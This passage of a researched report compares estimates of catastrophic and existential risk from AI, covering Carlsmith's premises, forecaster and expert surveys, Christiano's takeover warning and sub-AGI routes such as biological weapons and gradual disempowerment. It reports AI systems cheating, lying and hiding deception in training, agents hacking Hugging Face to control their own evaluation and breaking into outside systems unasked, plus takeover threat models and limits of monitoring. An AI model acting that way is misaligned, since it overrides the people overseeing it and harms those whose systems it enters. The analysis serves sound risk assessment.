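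For the fourth premise, he expects smaller incidents to give warning, and companies and governments to try hard to avoid a trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina. But the least careful developers may go ahead anyway and put pressure on the others to keep up. Even after damage on that scale, he thinks people are slightly more likely than not to regain control, so he gives the fifth premise a 40% chance.

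The total of about 5% includes futures in which APS systems do not become feasible by 2070. Dividing it by 65%, Carlsmith's probability that they will, gives a risk of about 8% if they do. Anyone who now considers feasibility by 2070 almost certain, but accepts his other five figures, should put the overall risk close to 8%.

The 8% only approximates the risk given AGI. An APS system could excel at a few powerful tasks without being an AGI, and an AGI that never made plans would not be an APS system. The estimate also excludes any catastrophe after 2070, even if APS systems exist by then. Carlsmith deliberately leaves out other dangers, including people using obedient AI to seize power.

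In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Since the first premise can't be more than 100% likely, the risk given APS systems must also be above 10% on his revised view. If he still gave the first premise 65%, that risk would be above 15%.

Using low and high values for all the premises, he got totals from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. Because the premises' probabilities are multiplied together, modest changes to several of them can change the total a lot. Raising the probability of the second premise by 10 percentage points, the fourth by 15, and the third and fifth by 20 each increases the risk, if the first premise is true, from 8% to 25%. Lowering them by the same amounts reduces it to about 1%.

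### Whether long chains push estimates down

One objection to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten conditions for AGI also applies to Carlsmith's six premises. When people estimate the later steps, they don't fully imagine that the earlier ones have happened. People also hesitate to call anything nearly certain. A forecaster who never goes above 80% on any step can't give the conclusion of a six-step argument more than about 26%, however strong the argument is. Catastrophe could also happen without one of the steps, for example if a company builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity even though there is little money in it.

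Carlsmith accepts that his total is a lower bound because it leaves out such cases, and he would add one or two percentage points for them. In reply to comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he doubted that they made up more than half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would double to about 10%.

His main reply is that estimating without steps has its own bias. If a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong, someone who estimates its probability all at once can easily forget some of them. He also tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

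Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls Carlsmith's 5% estimate much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Soares uses three steps, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His estimate is higher mostly because he thinks each step is far more likely. Using fewer steps explains little of the difference, since Carlsmith's own three-step version still gave 5%.

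In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project objects that Carlsmith asks how humanity might avoid catastrophe, when the better question is how it would reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If reaching such a state takes five successes, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of reaching it is only 33%. But multiplying many probabilities could make this estimate of safety too low, just as it could make Carlsmith's estimate of danger too low. A forecaster can work through both versions and treat any large gap between the results as a sign of bias.

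In the one direct test of this objection, Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters for the probability of each of Carlsmith's premises and for the overall probability. Carlsmith reports the final figures, from May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The group's median overall probability was 1%, but its medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%. The product of the medians need not equal the overall median, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that breaking a forecast into a chain of premises can lower the estimate severalfold.

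The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did (80%, 90% and 58%) and the other three lower ones (25%, 5% and 40%). The last premise is partly a moral judgement about how bad losing power would be, and replacing their 40% with his 95% raises the product only from 0.2% to 0.5%. They disagreed mainly over the fourth and fifth premises, which together have a probability of 26% on his figures and just over 1% on theirs. They thought it more likely than he did that developers would have trouble building safe systems, but were far more confident that society would contain the consequences.

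The forecasters also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. This figure is much better to quote than the 1% for the risk given AGI, because it is conditional on AGI and covers at least 130 years after AGI arrives. Carlsmith revised his view only slightly after seeing the results, because the forecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him and their skill at forecasting the distant future is unproven.

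### Asking people for the total

The best-known direct estimates come from AI Impacts' survey, which asks researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In December 2024 the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18%. The quoted wording is from the 2023 round, and Portfolio's account of the latest round closely matches it.

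Opinion may have changed less than the doubling of the median suggests. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers gave an answer of at least 10%. If two in every hundred had answered slightly less than 10% instead of 10% or slightly more, the median would have been under 10%. It might have been close to 5%, because people favour round numbers.

The mean is higher than the median because about a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 25% or more. The mean suits a reader who trusts every researcher equally, since it gives those high estimates their full weight. The median better describes a typical researcher.

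Both figures cover more than extinction. A researcher who answers 10% might think nearly all the danger is that people will survive but lose their power. A researcher can also give a 10% estimate without this danger being their main concern about AI. When researchers in a different survey of over 4,000 people described their main concern in their own words, only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio.

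People who work on the danger give much higher figures. The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in the field. In February 2026, its organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

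The question did not mention AI, so the answers also cover the risk of extinction or disempowerment from every other cause. One respondent said most of their probability came from the side effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Others disagreed about what disempowerment means. One would not count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone.

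The attendees' median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, with AGI defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in their dates account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

Selection affects the two surveys differently. AI Impacts invites researchers regardless of their views on the danger, but only 10% replied in 2024. If nonrespondents would have given a mean of 9%, the mean for everyone invited would be about 10%, compared with 18% among respondents. There is no direct evidence that the two groups differ this much, and the survey's precautions against bias make such a gap less likely.

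The summit's selection effect is much stronger, because people who think the danger is small rarely work on it or attend meetings about it. Its 25% figure helps show what committed specialists believe, but not what a neutral group would conclude after studying the subject just as closely.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagreed about AI risk would come closer to agreement after discussing each other's arguments at length. Its earlier tournament had found large disagreements about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the result in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. The concerned group came through referrals from Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from the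 wider effective altruism community.

For eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | At the end | AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields, by 2100 |
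|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 90% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 88% |

The institute chose the groups because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them doesn't measure how divided experts are. The gap narrowed only a little during the discussion, which is more informative. Many participants did not attribute even the changes they made in their estimates to the discussion. Misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's case well.

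Both groups expected very capable AI to arrive. They disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people in everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics could therefore imagine AI outperforming people at most cognitive work for centuries without replacing them in that role. Some expected a long tail of tasks that would still need humans, and some thought AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm.

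The two sides gave similar estimates for the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that period, and the sceptics gave 30%. Low estimates for this century can therefore come from expecting slow change as much as from confidence that AI is safe.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer should close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for a typical pair. The sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted real demonstrations. The concerned group cared more about progress in giving AI the right goals,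 so evidence that persuades one side may have little effect on the other.

### Arguments for a high estimate

Developers create a modern AI system by adjusting an enormous number of internal settings until it performs well in training, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares argues that developers therefore have no faulty line of code to fix when a system behaves badly. He thinks that if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best human at every mental task, the most likely result is the death of everyone on Earth.

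Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main training methods behind ChatGPT and now runs the Alignment Research Center, says that because training rewards high scores, it can produce models that cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to hide it better. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) compares a takeover to an incident in 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and took control of the computers running their own evaluation. The incident differed from a takeover mainly in that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and were not trying to take over completely.

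The incident is good evidence that training can produce goals nobody intended and that AI will sometimes break rules to pursue them, but it is weaker evidence of a coming takeover. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) lists several ways such an episode could end well, although Mowshowitz largely shares Christiano's fears. An AI that had secured its high score might not need further control, it might avoid seeking control because of the risk, or people might notice in time. The incident supports Carlsmith's third and fourth premises more than the fifth.

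A second argument is that AI could lead to catastrophe even if it obeys the people who control it. Dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do those people's jobs, a small group that controlled it could seize power and perhaps keep it permanently. In the February survey, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on this danger. Around 70% of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed considered authoritarian control of populations a substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years.

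Carlsmith's figure excludes this danger, so the total risk is higher than that figure. But the danger requires AI that can replace most of a state's staff, including its soldiers, and rivals that lack comparable AI. The outcome would also have to be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe. None of these surveys gives a separate probability for it, so a forecaster who wants to include it has to make one up or use a figure for all AI risk combined.

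The third argument is that progress may be too fast for people to correct their mistakes. If ten years of progress happened in one, as Christiano thinks it could, governments would have months to respond to problems that might otherwise have taken a decade to develop. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which supports the claim that progress is speeding up. That finding doesn't settle whether the speed will keep increasing, and Davidson found the evidence for that much weaker.

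### Paul Christiano's warning

Christiano began his three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals would run the world as humans do now, and that a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the American military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover. He also saw "material risk" within six to 18 months, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

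Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the true probability is much lower because people will be more careful, but he still calls it exceptionally high under realistic policies. He says that all such estimates are subjective opinions and that no quantitative model or reference class supports them.

On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast the same month, he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He described the risk of losing control over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and put it significantly above 10% at full speed. If all of that risk comes from superintelligence, it implies a more than 30% chance of losing control if superintelligence arrives within the year, which is consistent with his coin-flip estimate.

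Christiano used to expect powerful AI later. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, an earlier interview with Patel, he put its chance at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He attributes the change to AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science, and to METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz observes that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same scenario in 2016. His warning is therefore new evidence mainly about timing. Even on timing, it should not count as a fully independent opinion, because it relies partly on the METR report that Lifland and colleagues also used for their November forecasts.

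Other specialists are also worried, but less about the next few years. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, a Romanian news report, says that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. It adds that Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable", while the AI researcher Gary Marcus saw no credible scenario for extinction in the near term.

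### Arguments for a low estimate

The most developed case for a low estimate is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations must change how they work and are cautious with new tools where mistakes could do serious harm. They also argue that even a highly capable system need not be powerful, because people decide what to connect it to and are unlikely to trust it with important decisions before it has proved reliable in less important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put less effort into giving AI perfect goals and more into familiar controls, such as limited access, audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs.

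The argument is convincing for hospitals, banks and most other employers, but less so for the companies that build AI. They adopt their own models very quickly, as Anthropic did when it let Claude lead a growing share of its research. An AI that began a takeover there would need access to the company's computers, which it would have long before most of the economy had adopted it. The Hugging Face incident also shows that AI can gain power nobody chose to give it, since the agents gained control of their own evaluation.

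Another reason for optimism is that smaller disasters would probably come first and provoke a response. Carlsmith, who expects such warnings, points out that accidents led countries such as the United States to build far less nuclear power, and that people have largely refrained from cloning humans. An AI disaster could lead to recalls, new laws or an international ban.

Warnings help only if people act on them, and Carlsmith cites climate change as a case where clear evidence has not produced an adequate response. An AI with long-term goals might also give no warning, behaving well for years until seizing power was worth the risk. The early response to events in 2026 is mixed. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* (2026) lists a bill to ban superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders published in September, but two months later Christiano saw no evidence that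 the pace of AI would slow within four years.

The third case for a low estimate relies on ordinary incentives and defences. A company that released a dangerous product would risk lawsuits, regulation and the loss of its customers. People would also have help from other AI systems, and an AI that is more capable than any individual might still lose to governments and companies with good tools. An AI trying to take power would need money, computing power and factories, and would have to hide what it was doing while it acquired them.

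These obstacles make each step of a takeover harder. But if a safe system is slower or less capable than a risky one, a careful company will fall behind a careless one unless something forces both to take the same precautions. Antena 3 also reports Christiano's view that nobody has yet shown that two of the main technical defences work for advanced AI. These are using weaker models to supervise stronger ones and reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. He may be right about the methods but underestimate the people using them, who could catch a takeover early enough to stop it even with imperfect defences.

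### Which figures assume AGI

Most of the figures are overall probabilities of catastrophe, so the table shows them divided by the probability of AGI to estimate the risk if AGI is built. The safety leaders and AI Impacts' researchers did not say how likely AGI was over the whole period of the risk question, so the table uses assumed probabilities of 95% and 90%, respectively. The estimates for these two groups are upper limits, because some of the danger they had in mind may come from weaker AI or, for the safety leaders, from something else entirely.

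| Estimate | Figure | Period | What it assumes | Approximate risk given AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 5% | To 2070 | No condition | 8% |
| Good Judgment's superforecasters, 2023 | 6% | To 2200 | AGI by 2070 | 6% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | 0.12% | To 2100 | No condition | 0.13% |
| Concerned experts, 2023 | 20% | To 2100 | No condition | 23% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (median) | 10% | No end date | No condition | Up to 11% |
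| AI researchers, December 2024 (mean) | 18% | No end date | No condition | Up to 20% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 (median) | 25% | To 2100 | No condition | Up to 26% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 (mean) | 34% | To 2100 | No condition | Up to 36% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | About 50% | Not stated | Developers go as fast as they can | At least 50%, on that assumption |

The conversion barely changes most of the figures, because nearly all these groups think AGI is likely within the period. The range from 0.13% to 50% therefore comes almost entirely from different views of what AI would do and how well people would respond, rather than from disagreement about whether AGI will arrive.

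The estimates also cover different outcomes. Good Judgment's superforecasters doubted that humanity permanently losing power would be an existential catastrophe, while AI Impacts counts it alongside extinction. An OpenAI employee quoted by Mowshowitz complains that some people use "losing control" to mean that everyone dies and others use it to mean something much milder.

Ryan Greenblatt's estimates show how much this can matter. He guesses that if AI takes over, half of the people now alive would die on average, and humans would have a 25% chance of going extinct within 300 years. A 20% chance of takeover would then mean only a 5% chance of extinction. The chance of a global catastrophe, with more than 10% of people dead within five years, could be anywhere from close to zero to 20%, because the average doesn't specify how often a takeover would kill that many people or how quickly.

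## Dangers from AI systems that fall short of AGI

A forecaster who considers only AGI-driven catastrophes will miss any that weaker AI causes. Such a catastrophe could also stop the research that would have led to AGI.

AI systems that fall short of AGI may be able to cause mass harm in five ways: through biological weapons, cyberattacks, errors in critical infrastructure, military use, and a gradual loss of human influence. These differ in the capabilities the AI would need, whether current systems have them, and what would limit the harm.

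### What forecasters count as a disaster

Two surveys published in 2026 give high probabilities of serious harm from AI, but their thresholds are far below the 800 million deaths that define a global catastrophe. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the LEAP panel estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. A single airliner crash can exceed that death threshold. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

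These forecasters seem to expect such an event before AGI. The experts gave a 50% chance that the event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035, which makes their overall probability for 2035 about 31%. A few weeks earlier, the panel's experts had given AGI roughly a 20% chance by 2039. Even if every future with AGI by 2039 included such an event by 2035, at least 11 of the 31 percentage points would come from futures without AGI by 2039. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from different questions and because the panel might not agree that AGI exists until some time after it arrives.

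The other survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 if companies and governments took no extra precautions.

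In this study, "catastrophic" meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something less tangible, such as democracy. One million deaths is about an eight-hundredth of the threshold for a global catastrophe. The financial threshold is even lower. Carlsmith's comparison implies that Hurricane Katrina did about $170 billion of damage, so an AI accident as costly as Katrina would qualify even if nobody died.

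| Risk | Chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 | The same, with cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous abilities, such as deception or designing weapons | 22% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Races between AI developers or states | 17% | 7% |

Adding these figures together would be a mistake. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85% if they were independent and 10% if they always happened together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, since an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong in either of the first two rows.

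The experts were specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a record of accuracy, and some had volunteered to take part. The study also did not tell them to assume no AGI by 2030, so some may have been imagining AGI. Its results are good evidence that specialists expect serious harm soon, but they do not measure the risk of a global catastrophe from weaker AI.

### Biological weapons

A contagious disease can kill far more people than its makers could reach themselves, so a small group could do enormous damage if AI gave it the specialised knowledge it lacked. This danger does not require AGI, because an AI could supply that knowledge without being able to do most other jobs.

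It is unclear whether current AI systems can give novices enough help to develop biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices do this. Leading models do better than experts on some written biology tests, but laboratory work takes practical skills that those tests don't measure.

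Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off.

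In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it. So few people finished that this result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The group with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Still, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because practical skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

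The trial can't show how much newer models would help. By late 2026 the models it tested were more than a year old, and the participants had only four hours of training in using them. Trained biologists might also benefit more than novices, because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions. On the other hand, the researchers provided a working laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks. Somebody who completed all of them would still be a long way from having a weapon. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

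A forecaster who includes this danger needs to estimate how much AI adds to an existing risk. Suppose that without AI there is a 0.1% chance each year that an engineered disease causes a global catastrophe. Over 25 years, the chance would be about 2.5%. If AI multiplied the yearly chance by 1.4, the 25-year total would be 3.4%, so AI would add about 1 percentage point. If it multiplied the yearly chance by 2.6, the total would be 6.3%, and AI would add about 4 points.

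The multipliers in this example come from the trial, which measured success at a laboratory task rather than at an attack. AI could increase the danger by more than these multipliers if it led many more people to believe they could carry out an attack. The increase could be smaller if the hardest parts were ones that AI cannot help with, such as obtaining materials and working unnoticed. After a release, the number of deaths would also depend on how quickly governments detected the disease, isolated the sick and distributed vaccines.

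### Cyberattacks and the incidents of 2026

Current AI systems can find and exploit weaknesses in software, both of which are necessary for a cyberattack. According to Bengio and colleagues, security analyses by AI companies indicate that criminals and government-linked groups already use AI tools in their operations.

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, though nobody had asked them to. The most famous case was the attack on Hugging Face. None of these agents was close to AGI by the stricter definitions, so an AI can take harmful, unauthorised action long before it can do most human work.

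These incidents are much weaker evidence about how much harm such systems could cause. Breaking into a company's computers is very different from keeping control of them after people have noticed, or from using them to kill anyone. The break-ins happened during tests, so they also don't show how often agents would do the same in ordinary use.

The most likely large-scale harm from cyberattacks is financial. Americans reported to the FBI that they lost $10.3 billion to online crime in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what would happen next under different rates of AI progress.

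| Reported losses, median expert forecast | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress to 2030 | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress to 2030 | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

If losses rise steadily between those years, they will total about $170 billion from 2026 to 2030 even with slow progress. AI would cause only part of those losses. Still, if an expert added up losses over several years, ordinary fraud could pass the Delphi study's financial threshold without any single event that people would call a catastrophe.

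Cyberattackers would have to cut off power, water or food in many countries for months to kill hundreds of millions of people. Countries use different equipment, and engineers would work to restore it. AI could make it easier to attack many targets at once, and some LEAP forecasters argued that it favours attackers because so many organisations depend on old software and on people who make mistakes. But defenders can use AI too, and a cyberattack seems more likely to worsen another disaster, such as a war, than to cause a global catastrophe by itself.

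### Infrastructure errors and military use

When LEAP's forecasters explained what might cause an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, they most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They mentioned military systems next most often, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

An AI without any remarkable ability can cause an accident in a power grid or a water system if it is good enough for people to rely on but still fails sometimes. Current systems fit that description, since Bengio and colleagues find that they excel at some difficult tasks and fail at some much simpler ones. Better AI might reduce this danger, unless people responded by trusting it with more.

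Most infrastructure failures affect one region, and staff can often switch off a faulty system and run the equipment by hand. A failure could spread much further if many countries relied on the same AI model and it made the same mistake everywhere. Even then, it would kill hundreds of millions of people only if services stayed down for a long time in much of the world.

Existing military AI systems can to some extent recognise targets, guide weapons and advise commanders, and none of these tasks requires AGI. With conventional weapons, the number of deaths depends largely on how many weapons an army has and how long it keeps fighting, so a faulty targeting system could kill many civilians without coming close to a global catastrophe.

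Nuclear weapons remove that limit because governments already have enough of them to kill a large share of humanity. An AI that mistook a harmless signal for an attack, or gave bad advice in a crisis, could help start a nuclear war. The AI would need influence over the decision more than intelligence. Governments can reduce the danger by requiring people to check every warning and make the final decision, although a person with only minutes to decide may accept what the system recommends. A nuclear war would count as AI-driven only if it would not have happened without AI, which might be impossible to establish afterwards. Neither survey gives a separate probability for an AI-driven nuclear war.

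### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of their future without any attack or accident. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Businesses need workers, and workers spend their wages on what they want. For over a century, about 60% of the American economy's output has gone to paying for labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can protest or refuse to obey.

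If AI did people's work more cheaply, companies and governments would have less reason to care what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. This could happen without any AI planning a takeover, because a company that kept its human staff would lose business to one that replaced them, and a government that refused to automate would fall behind its rivals.

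The parts of society might also fail to protect each other. If AI took most jobs, for example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the government for money, and the government would no longer need their taxes. They might live comfortably for a while but be unable to change how their country was run. In the worst case, AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy until some people could no longer afford necessities.

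Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account covers how each change would reinforce the others but not how people would resist. Workers might strike, voters might demand bans, and countries might take different paths. There is some reason to expect resistance, since the median LEAP expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

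Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect competition to defeat it, because those who give up the benefits of AI will lose influence to those who don't. Competition is a serious problem for any country that acts alone, but it is a weaker argument against an international agreement. Neither paper estimates how likely such an agreement would be to hold. Resistance could also be dangerous. Jedlička suggests that the mere expectation of very powerful AI might cause severe social conflict, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail. Such a conflict could happen before AGI existed.

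It is less clear that gradual disempowerment itself could happen without AGI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the AI ability it requires as "variable" rather than tying it to one level. Kulveit and colleagues also say that no single leap in ability is necessary. But they assume that machines will eventually outcompete people in "almost all societal functions", including work, decisions, art and companionship. That is close to full automation of labour, a stricter milestone than LEAP's AGI, so the scenario still needs AGI even though it doesn't need a scheming AI.

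They also quote a probability that rests on the same assumption. The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave a 50% chance, in addition to other dangers, that humanity will gradually hand control of the Earth to AGI "after it's developed" and die out as a result. That figure is therefore not part of the risk from weaker AI.

A catastrophe could begin with systems weaker than AGI, and its early stages could do lasting damage. A dictator who used AI to replace most police, soldiers and officials would be much harder to remove, even if people still did most other work. AI can already help with surveillance, but replacing that many people would take far more reliable systems than those of 2026, and robots for much of the physical work.

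A forecast by the LEAP panel gives some idea of the political danger, though it is about a world with AGI. It is conditional on rapid progress, which the Forecasting Research Institute defines as AI that can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that case, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

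### Many services instead of one system

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a different way AI might become powerful without anyone building an AGI. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) describes a future in which developers build many AI services, each for a particular kind of task, such as translating documents or designing machines. Some of these services would develop new ones. Together they could eventually do almost anything, although none would need to be a single mind with its own long-term goals.

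This would remove some of the danger Carlsmith describes, because his argument depends on systems that make plans and seek power. For example, money or influence would be of little use to a service that only translates text. People could also use one service to check another. But Drexler expects that such services could still help people with bad intentions and make dangerous agents easier to build.

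Whether this future avoids AGI depends on how AGI is defined. In a talk transcribed in Effective Altruism's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler said that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI. He chose a different term because people usually take AGI to mean an agent. So he was rejecting the idea of a single all-purpose agent, but he still expected AI to become fully general. *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, a later restatement that accounts for large language models, still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

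A full set of such services could count as HLMI, or as AGI on Tom Davidson's definition, because neither requires one machine to do everything. Separate services would not count for Metaculus' question about weakly general AI, which requires a single unified system. They could count under LEAP's definition, depending on whether a company sold them as one product. A catastrophe caused by these services might therefore be classed as AGI-driven in one forecast but not in another, even if both forecasters expected the same events.

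AI has also developed differently from how many readers pictured the future Drexler described. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that developers now train one large general model and adapt it cheaply to many tasks. Suppose automating each task separately cost $1 trillion, while building a general model cost $999 billion and adapting it to each task cost $1 billion. Automating ten tasks would cost $10 trillion separately, but about $1 trillion with the general model. Once a company had paid for the general model, it could automate many more tasks very quickly.

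If this is right, there may be only a short period in which AI can do a large share of human work but is not yet AGI. That would leave less time for weaker AI to cause a catastrophe and for people to prepare for AGI. According to the post, most AI products would also be built on a few general models, so a flaw in one of those models could appear throughout the economy. This makes a worldwide infrastructure failure more plausible than if every service had been built separately. It also means governments would have only a few companies to supervise.

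### Which routes could reach global scale

The table gives a judgement on each route, based on the ability it requires and what limits the harm it could do. None of the surveys included questions about the routes in this form.

| Route | Do systems of late 2026 have the ability? | Could it kill over 10% of humanity without AGI? | Could it cause an existential catastrophe without AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
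| Biological weapons | Unclear | Plausible | Unlikely |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Unlikely on its own | Very unlikely |
| Infrastructure errors | Yes | Unlikely on its own | Very unlikely |
| Military use | Yes, to some extent | Plausible, through nuclear weapons | Unlikely |
| Gradual loss of influence | No | Unlikely | Possible if a dictatorship became permanent, but the full scenario needs AGI |

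Biological and nuclear weapons stand out because the AI would need to do only a small part of the damage. A disease spreads by itself, and nuclear arsenals already exist. Extinction is much harder to cause than mass death, since some people live in remote places and survivors could rebuild. Permanent disempowerment would require someone or something to keep control indefinitely, and AI that falls short of AGI is poorly suited to that.

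A catastrophe caused by AI that falls short of AGI is plausible but may be unlikely. LEAP's median expert gives AI only a 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow until 2030. The chance from weaker AI alone may be even lower, because the 2% also covers catastrophes caused by any AGI that arrives between 2030 and 2100.

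## Dangers from other technologies, and how much of the total comes from AI

A nuclear war or a pandemic could kill more than 10% of humanity even if nobody ever built AGI. Estimates for these other disasters make an estimate of the danger from AI easier to judge. If AI has a 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe this century, AI's share of the total risk depends on whether everything else together has a 1% chance or a 20% chance. Some of the other dangers, unlike AGI, also have a long record from which to calculate a base rate.

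### Dangers with a record and dangers without one

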